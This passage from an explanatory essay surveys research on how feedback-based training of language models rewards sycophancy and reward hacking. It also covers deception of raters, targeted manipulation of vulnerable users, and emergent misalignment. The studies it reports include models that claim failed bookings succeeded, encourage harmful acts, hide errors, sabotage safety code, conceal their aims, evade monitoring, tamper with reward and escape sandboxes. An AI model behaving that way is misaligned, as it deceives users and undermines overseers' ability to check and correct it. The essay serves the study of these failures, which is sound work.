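r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

on prompts that express a false belief. A is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 otherwise. The smallest sufficient penalty is

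λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)},

where m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. In the example of the missed mistakes, λ comes to 0.41, exactly the raters' unwanted bonus for agreement.

With that penalty, the policy gives the agreeable answer 30% of the time, as it did before training. This is much better than 76%, but informed raters would have brought the rate close to zero. The penalty prevents harm from the biased comparisons, but it cannot provide the improvement that accurate ones would have produced.

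The developer also needs to know which prompts contain false beliefs and which answers endorse them. Users often imply their beliefs, and an answer can endorse one by what it leaves out, so any automatic detector will make mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score during best-of-N selection, but no one has yet tested whether Shapira and colleagues' minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

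### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

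OpenAI first wrote about the update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May is more cautious. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when they were combined. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

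Changing the weights on the reward signals could reverse the policy's behaviour even if the signals themselves stayed the same. Suppose the main signal scores correcting the user one point above agreeing, while users' ratings score agreeing two points above correcting. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correcting the user scores 0.4 points higher overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, agreeing scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI published no such figures, nor any experiment that removed one change at a time, so its account is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

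OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

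The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the reward. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a policy that learned to agree from those ratings will also score well on them. The testers' unease was a more independent check, even though nobody could quantify it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over behavioural problems, even when measures such as A/B tests looked good.

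### Optimising a reward model too far

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports over-optimisation that occurred without any wrong labels. A gold model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the answer it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised policies against the proxies.

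The rise and fall of the gold reward followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves are

best-of-N: gold reward = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level when d is 5. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

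Larger proxy reward models delayed the decline, and more data generally helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The models were from the GPT-3 family, so these particular thresholds are mostly of historical interest.

The decline in the gold reward shows that the proxies had errors other than independent noise. If a proxy's score were the gold reward plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal width, selecting for a high proxy score would pick up real quality and lucky noise equally. The gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues suggest that proxies misjudge answers unlike those in their training data. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout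 the training data, a proxy might keep adding points for length well past the length that helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). When GPT-4 judged quality, the curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

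Aouad and colleagues applied the exponential reweighting formula directly to pools of 8,192 answers per prompt, and more comparisons raised the achievable gold reward as slowly as they had under best-of-N. The square-root-of-logarithm curve is less certain than the slow growth, because in one main test it explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%.

In all the experiments with gold models, the same model that produced the labels later scored the policy, so the labels matched what the designers wanted. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because real raters sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

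### Reward models that learn a correlate of quality

A reward model can predict raters' choices very accurately and still have learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a patient with a spoon or scratch an itch. A program that knew the true reward compared recorded attempts, and the researchers trained a reward model for each task on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained policies on either the learned or the true reward.

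| Task | Accuracy of the reward model on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more points as the spoon moved forward, rather than as it got closer to the mouth. Both rules reward the same movements while the spoon is in front of the face, but the learned rule gives a higher score for moving the spoon behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with success in the recordings, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

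Each learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one, so the fault was in the reward, not the later training. The researchers' usual check, which measures a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, could not detect this fault because the new comparisons came from the same kind of attempts as the old ones. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

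Removing irrelevant information, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, generally helped, but removing relevant information hurt performance badly. In another version of the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had data about the food and 4.0% when it did not. Without that data, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth and spilled the food. A chat assistant's raters may likewise base their choices on something that isn't in the text, and the reward model can then learn only from whatever in the text correlates with it.

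The same experiments also suggest that random label errors are not always mild. Tien and colleagues tried four kinds of noise, including random choices that followed the Bradley-Terry formula and random flips of 10% of labels. The reward models' accuracy stayed high, but the policies did much worse. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect labels when measured on the recorded attempts, but further from it on the behaviour that training led to. Random errors may preserve the order of familiar answers, as the Bradley-Terry arithmetic implies, and still make the reward model less reliable elsewhere. The reward models were small networks for robot control, so it is uncertain how strongly this applies to language models.

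### When the policy writes the answers that raters compare

In RLHF, the policy usually writes the answers that raters compare, so its tendencies determine which features correlate with quality in the training data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a policy can strengthen one of its biases in this way even when the raters judge every answer correctly.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond in one of two ways to prompts containing "can you". About half the time it wrote a good answer that mentioned "AI", whether or not AI was relevant, and otherwise it wrote a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. When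 human raters did the same task, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the comparisons did not record why an answer won, and the reward model trained on them scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. The policy mentioned AI in 19.4% of its answers before further training and in nearly all of them after either reinforcement learning or DPO. Picking the best of 16 answers raised the rate from 20% to 60%.

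The amplified bias can be much more harmful than an unnecessary word. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and a desire for self-preservation, and best-of-N selection amplified all of them. Even when answers with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it, selection raised the keyword's frequency from 11.0% to 33.2%. The frequency did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

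Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem, because even a reward model without the bias can amplify it. The researchers tried four independent reward models, all of which scored otherwise similar answers higher without the keyword, but best-of-N selection still made the keyword more common. According to the covariance formula, selection increases any habit that goes with high scores among the policy's own answers, and here the good answers were the ones with the keyword.

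The biased comparisons also affected models that had never learned to link the keyword with quality. Training on a reward model built from those comparisons raised the keyword's frequency from 10.0% to 21.4% in one such model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. In a separate test with mostly ordinary comparisons, training amplified the keyword's use once 5% of the comparisons paired a preferred answer containing the keyword with a rejected answer lacking it.

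None of three reward-modelling methods designed to resist reward hacking removed the bias while preserving the full gain in quality. With one, the policy's answers beat the starting model's more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the keyword. The other two limited the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but those policies beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively. Collecting fresh comparisons from each newly trained policy suppressed the bias by the fifth round, again with a smaller gain in quality. The bias fell because nearly all of the answers being compared by then contained the keyword, so the new comparisons no longer rewarded it.

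Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces a link strong enough to matter. The policy did not need to know about its training or intend to influence it. A weaker link could arise by accident, for example if a model's most careful answers also reflected the politics of the well-written sources it learned from. Raters who rewarded the care would then reward the politics too, even if they always picked the better answer.

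## Errors that raters cannot see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgments of which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the object, but from the camera's position they couldn't see that it hadn't.

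The training method came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots while asking non-experts for feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Supervision like this takes little human time, but people see very little of the behaviour they are rewarding.

If a rater lacks the time, knowledge or view to notice a mistake, an answer that hides the mistake gets as much reward as one that avoids it, and the answer that hides it may be easier to produce. A second camera would have shown raters what the robot hand was actually doing, but mistakes in a long document or a complicated program are harder to make visible.

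### Raters with a few minutes to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program for a difficult problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, an average of 34.

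The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

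| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in share of outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Rater accuracy before RLHF | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Rater accuracy after RLHF | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

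The models themselves became barely more accurate. To keep the comparison fair, the last two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first column, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the change was not caused by a few gullible people. The raters had not stopped trying either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

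Before RLHF, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and raters noticed the contradictions. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing quotations and statistics. The programs also became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

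Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning alone did not.

### A dispute over the reading results

The reading results are weaker evidence than they appear. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and the policy saw only its first few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The policy could rarely find the right answer,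 and the reward model could not tell whether an answer was right, so the policy could increase its reward mainly by sounding persuasive.

They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the text but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the original pattern seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study, so they did not measure whether people would still accept more of the wrong answers.

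The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions had their endings cut off because they were too long for the model's input, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique that includes a reply from Wen's team, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

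Wen's team replies that many training systems shorten texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. This reply has some merit, because a rater who cannot read the source is in the same position as the team's reward model. But the original paper presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF, and a developer who supplied the full text would probably have got a more truthful model. The programming result is better evidence that training can teach a model to make errors that competent people miss.

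*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found, on other tasks, that high satisfaction ratings can accompany less honest answers. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model made more unverified claims and more often misled with statements that were literally true. The experiment did not measure whether people became worse at spotting errors, so it supports Wen and colleagues' findings only indirectly.

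### When only a few users can be manipulated

A policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But users' messages reveal a good deal about them before they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by another language model. Each round of training used ratings of Llama's latest conversations. In one scenario, Llama tried to book a ticket and received an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so Llama learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and Llama learned to encourage them. Before training,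 Llama almost never behaved this way, but harmful replies emerged within a few rounds.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the second scenario easy to manipulate, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained policy encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A policy that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rates highly averages 1. That is only 0.04 better than always giving sound advice, but the policy gains two points in every conversation with a vulnerable user, without changing how it treats anyone else. A developer who checked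 the ratings would find 98% of them correct.

The prompts in this experiment described each user's character, which made the groups easy to separate. The result held even when the prompts did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behaviour in two ways. Mixing in data from standard safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the total. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations worked better in some scenarios. But in the booking scenario, the policy stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem, since the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users did no worse on them than the starting model.

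Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from this kind of feedback. But no real people took part, and the researchers concede that one of their four scenarios was unrealistic. The experiments therefore do not estimate how many users would reward harmful replies, or how recognisable those users would be.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The booking scenario is an example of partial observability, in which the policy has information that the rater lacks. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze RLHF in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their assumptions about the hypothetical rater favor RLHF. She knows what she wants, forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief.

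Let J be the average true value of what a policy does, and J_obs the average value that the rater would assign after seeing her part of it. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF finds the policy with the highest J_obs. The two quantities are related by

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates it.

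If RLHF produces a policy that is not the best, and the best policy is not the one that looks best to the rater, then the RLHF policy has a higher apparent return J_obs and a lower true return J than the best policy. The rater's overestimation minus her underestimation, E⁺ − E⁻, must therefore be larger for the RLHF policy. She overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value to make a better impression. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

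Both failures can occur when an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. The set-ups come from the paper, but the numbers here are invented. Suppose an installation works half the time. A success is worth 4 points, a reported failure −2, and a hidden failure −4 because nobody knows to fix it. Installing with error messages left on is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with them switched off is worth 0.

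The log is empty both when the AI hides a failure and when it never tries the task. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, she values it at −0.4. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.8 points, so RLHF rewards it more than honesty. Honesty would look better only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

As an example of overjustification, suppose a second package installs correctly 90% of the time, and does so without a message. The agent can also print a long log as proof that the installation worked, but the user loses a point by reading it. Failures always appear in the log and are worth −2.

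| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if the rater thinks half of empty logs mean success | Apparent value if she thinks 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Installs with a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

A sceptical rater ends up with an agent that produces the long log, and a trusting rater with one that does nothing. The quiet installation doesn't look best to raters at any level of trust, because doing nothing leaves the same empty log without the risk of an error.

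Lang and colleagues tested a remedy in four small simulations of this kind. They gave the training program an exact description of what the rater could see and what the rater believed. The program found the best policy in three of the simulations, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. Real developers don't know their raters' beliefs this precisely. In some settings even that knowledge would not be enough, because several rewards would lead the rater to make the same choices.

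### The argument that a perfect learner copies the rater

Some researchers expect this problem to become far more dangerous as models improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a stark version of this argument in a 2022 list of reasons he expects advanced AI to be lethal. In item 20, he writes that "Human raters make systematic errors—regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." When raters are fooled, a model that predicts high ratings for answers that look true to them will be more accurate than one that predicts high ratings for true answers. Learning perfectly from ratings therefore produces a model of the rater, including the rater's mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people giving them. In the version on the website of MIRI, the institute he co-founded, he writes that people are not on course to solve the problems on his list in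 time, on the first critical try, though he does not claim they are insoluble.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe a closely related problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. Its developers also train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases that people can judge. It could learn to report what it has worked out about the diamond, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls direct translation. Or it could become a "human simulator", which answers with what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera, the video looks just as it would if the diamond were safe. The human simulator then gives the same answer in both cases, as ARC's *ELK prize results* points out.

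If people judge every training case correctly, direct translation and the human simulator both score 100%, so the training score gives no reason to prefer either. If people are fooled in 1% of the cases, direct translation scores 99% and the human simulator still scores 100%. Removing the wrong labels would make the scores equal again but would not favour the honest answer.

The argument for catastrophe depends on several premises:

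- Raters' mistakes are regular and common enough for a model to learn them.
- Training continues until the model has learned them.
- The policy pursues high ratings strongly enough to reach situations where the ratings are badly wrong.
- Those situations are disastrous, and other parts of training do not steer the policy away from them.

### Are the errors large enough to matter?

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue about item 20, one participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be lethal. The other agrees that slight errors are harmless if the model is approximately right everywhere, but thinks that human ratings are very far from what people want in some situations. Even everyday judgments can be well off, as in his example of a day at a theme park where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30%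 of the memory.

The sceptic also suggests that a huge and varied set of examples might specify every aspect of happiness that matters. Her opponent accepts that an AI could form a roughly human concept of happiness, and would do so even without labels, but he expects training on ratings to make it pursue the rating process instead of that concept. They disagree about how future systems will generalise, and neither has measurements.

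Experiments on smaller models give some support to both. An error can be too rare for training to find, which happened with the less common wrongly rewarded phrases that Egashira and colleagues tested. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the error applied to only 2% of users, but training still found it because the prompt contained information about where it applied.

### Can a model do better than its labels?

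A model does not have to reproduce every mistake in its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, to simulate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model. With an extra training term that favored its own confident predictions over the labels, it came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much worse for reward models, where ordinary fine-tuning closed only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

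*Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) identifies two reasons why a student model can outperform the teacher that labeled its training data. The student can correct labels that conflict with the pattern in the rest of the data, and it can extend what it has learned to cases that the teacher's labels do not cover. Correction is easiest when the wrong labels look like noise. It is harder when the teacher always makes the same mistake on the same kind of question, because the mistake is then part of the pattern the student learns.

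*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies every label never disagrees with its teacher, so it has no guaranteed gain. The paper therefore warns against training too long on weak labels. Yudkowsky's argument is about a learner that fits the ratings perfectly, so stopping training earlier is one way to avoid its conclusion.

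It is unclear how far these results apply to human raters. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may predict people's mistakes more easily than a small model's. In addition, the student in these experiments learns from fixed labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and is rewarded for any that the rater wrongly likes.

A model also learns a great deal from text before anyone rates its answers, and developers can supplement ratings with rewards from automatic checkers. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when they were rewarded for actual correctness. But rewarding correctness requires a way to establish the truth, which raters of hard questions lack. Williams and colleagues' safety data came from other conversations and barely changed how the model treated vulnerable users. Training signals other than ratings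 seem to help most when they cover the cases that raters get wrong.

The programming experiment is strong evidence that training can increase people's approval of wrong work, even when they are competent and paid to be right. It does not establish that the model had accurate information about its own programs and withheld it, as the human simulator would. To test that, researchers would need questions that reliably fool the raters but for which the model demonstrably has the correct answer. They could then check whether training moves the model's answers towards the facts or towards the raters' mistaken beliefs.

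## How a rewarded error spreads to other behaviour

Developers often apply a reward to only some training prompts, such as coding tasks or requests for a particular tone, but the habits it encourages can also appear in answers to other prompts. In 2026, OpenAI traced the cause of a mostly harmless case in which its models kept mentioning goblins.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff counted these words only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them and asked to include them in a check of verbal tics. The increases did not look alarming, and the company did not yet look for a cause.

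The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the creature mentions were concentrated in answers written with the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose this personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

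The instructions alone could explain some of this, since a playful writer may well mention goblins. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to check whether training had also rewarded the habit. Codex compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither, so differences between tasks could not account for differences in reward. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out from the other reward signals. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

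The audit doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Either way, training on that reward would make mentions of goblins more common.

A third of the mentions of goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI measured how often the words came up during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had risen from 1% to 5%, a rate of 0.02% without them would have risen to about 0.1%.

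### How the habit reached other prompts

The exponential formula for the ideal result of RLHF predicts no such spread. It adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, so a reward given only with the Nerdy instructions would change nothing elsewhere. But a real network uses the same adjustable numbers for every prompt. Suppose training takes one small step to reward answer y′ to prompt x′. The effect on some answer y to a different prompt x is roughly

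change in log π(y|x) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y′|x′)⟩.

Here η is the size of the step and A is how far the reward for y′ was above average. Each ∇log π lists the adjustments that would make an answer more likely, and the angle brackets measure how much the two lists overlap. If they overlap, rewarding one answer also makes the other more likely. Adding the same amount to two log-probabilities multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so if the network produces goblins in much the same way with and without the Nerdy instructions, they should become more common by about the same factor in both cases. OpenAI measured nearly equal relative growth, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

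The habit also spread through the training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, and some of the reused outputs mentioned goblins. Fine-tuning on them made the next model more likely to mention goblins, whether or not any reward still favoured doing so. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a tic, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

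OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions. The company reports no training run that omitted only the Nerdy reward. Its explanation is convincing because the audit, the timing and the fine-tuning data all support it, but it doesn't establish how much each route contributed.

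### From verbal tics to misconduct

Researchers worry less about harmless quirks than about emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much worse behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a stranger follow-up, in which a model trained to call birds by their 19th-century names also claimed that a woman's proper place is in the home.

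*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) discusses one interpretation, that narrow training changes the character the model plays. A language model is trained on text by many kinds of people. If it then has to produce 19th-century bird names, it can fit the examples by writing like someone from the 19th century, which leads it to express opinions from that period too.

In both experiments, researchers wrote the bad or odd examples themselves. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could pick up wider misbehaviour from cheating that it had learned through reinforcement learning, and reported the results in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training on synthetic documents or through the prompt.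 They then trained it on coding environments, each consisting of a task and the program that scores it. They chose these environments from Anthropic's production training because the model could cheat in them.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also started to do things that no reward had encouraged, including cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked what its goals were, about half of its responses included reasoning on how to hide its real aims and appear well behaved. When they had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Later RLHF on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

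The set-up was artificial in two ways: the researchers told the model about the cheats, and they chose environments where those cheats would earn rewards. Telling the model may matter less than it seems. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study in which Chen and colleagues trained a variety of models in flawed environments, and nearly all of them began to cheat spontaneously. For instance, a model that graded its own work came across the exploit by chance, earned a reward and then repeated it. But Chen and colleagues scored the models on cheating and on the intended task, so their results support only the first half of MacDiarmid and colleagues' account, that models find the cheats, and don't show that sabotage or deception follows.

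### Anthropic's model trained on 80 flawed environments

In the summer of 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic ran a larger experiment. Researchers trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training runs, and reviewers had judged the others easy to cheat in.

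The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on recent security incidents, with a second language model generating the results of each action. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems inside the company and at other companies. It was willing to tamper with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat, and gave dangerous weapons advice when a grader rewarded it for doing so. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

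The comparison with the earlier version makes it likely that the flawed environments caused the change. However, Anthropic gives no rates in its summary. All 80 environments also had a known weakness, so the experiment is closer to a worst case than to a normal training run.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the model did no worse than an ordinary Opus on tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to be persuaded to escape to the open internet. It would do such things if the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. The insecure-code model, by contrast, misbehaved even in casual conversation. The two experiments used different models, examples and training methods, so it is unclear which difference kept the misbehaviour within graded tasks.

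A model like this would pass many safety tests, because a tester who asks for help with a crime in an ordinary chat would get a refusal. It might still be dangerous in long automated tasks, where it can often see a score.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

The obvious remedy is to repair the environments. When developers can't find every flaw, they can also tell the model during training that it may cheat, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) call inoculation prompting. For example, if developers expect a model to learn to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, they add an instruction to the training prompts asking for such code. After training, they leave the instruction out. In four experiments with supervised fine-tuning, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without much loss of the skills the training was meant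 to teach.

The reasoning is that rewarding the same action can teach a model different lessons, depending on its instructions. A model rewarded for cheating when told not to learns to ignore its instructions, and perhaps to play a dishonest character. If it was asked to cheat, it is only doing as it was told, and training also needs to change it less because it was already inclined to follow the request.

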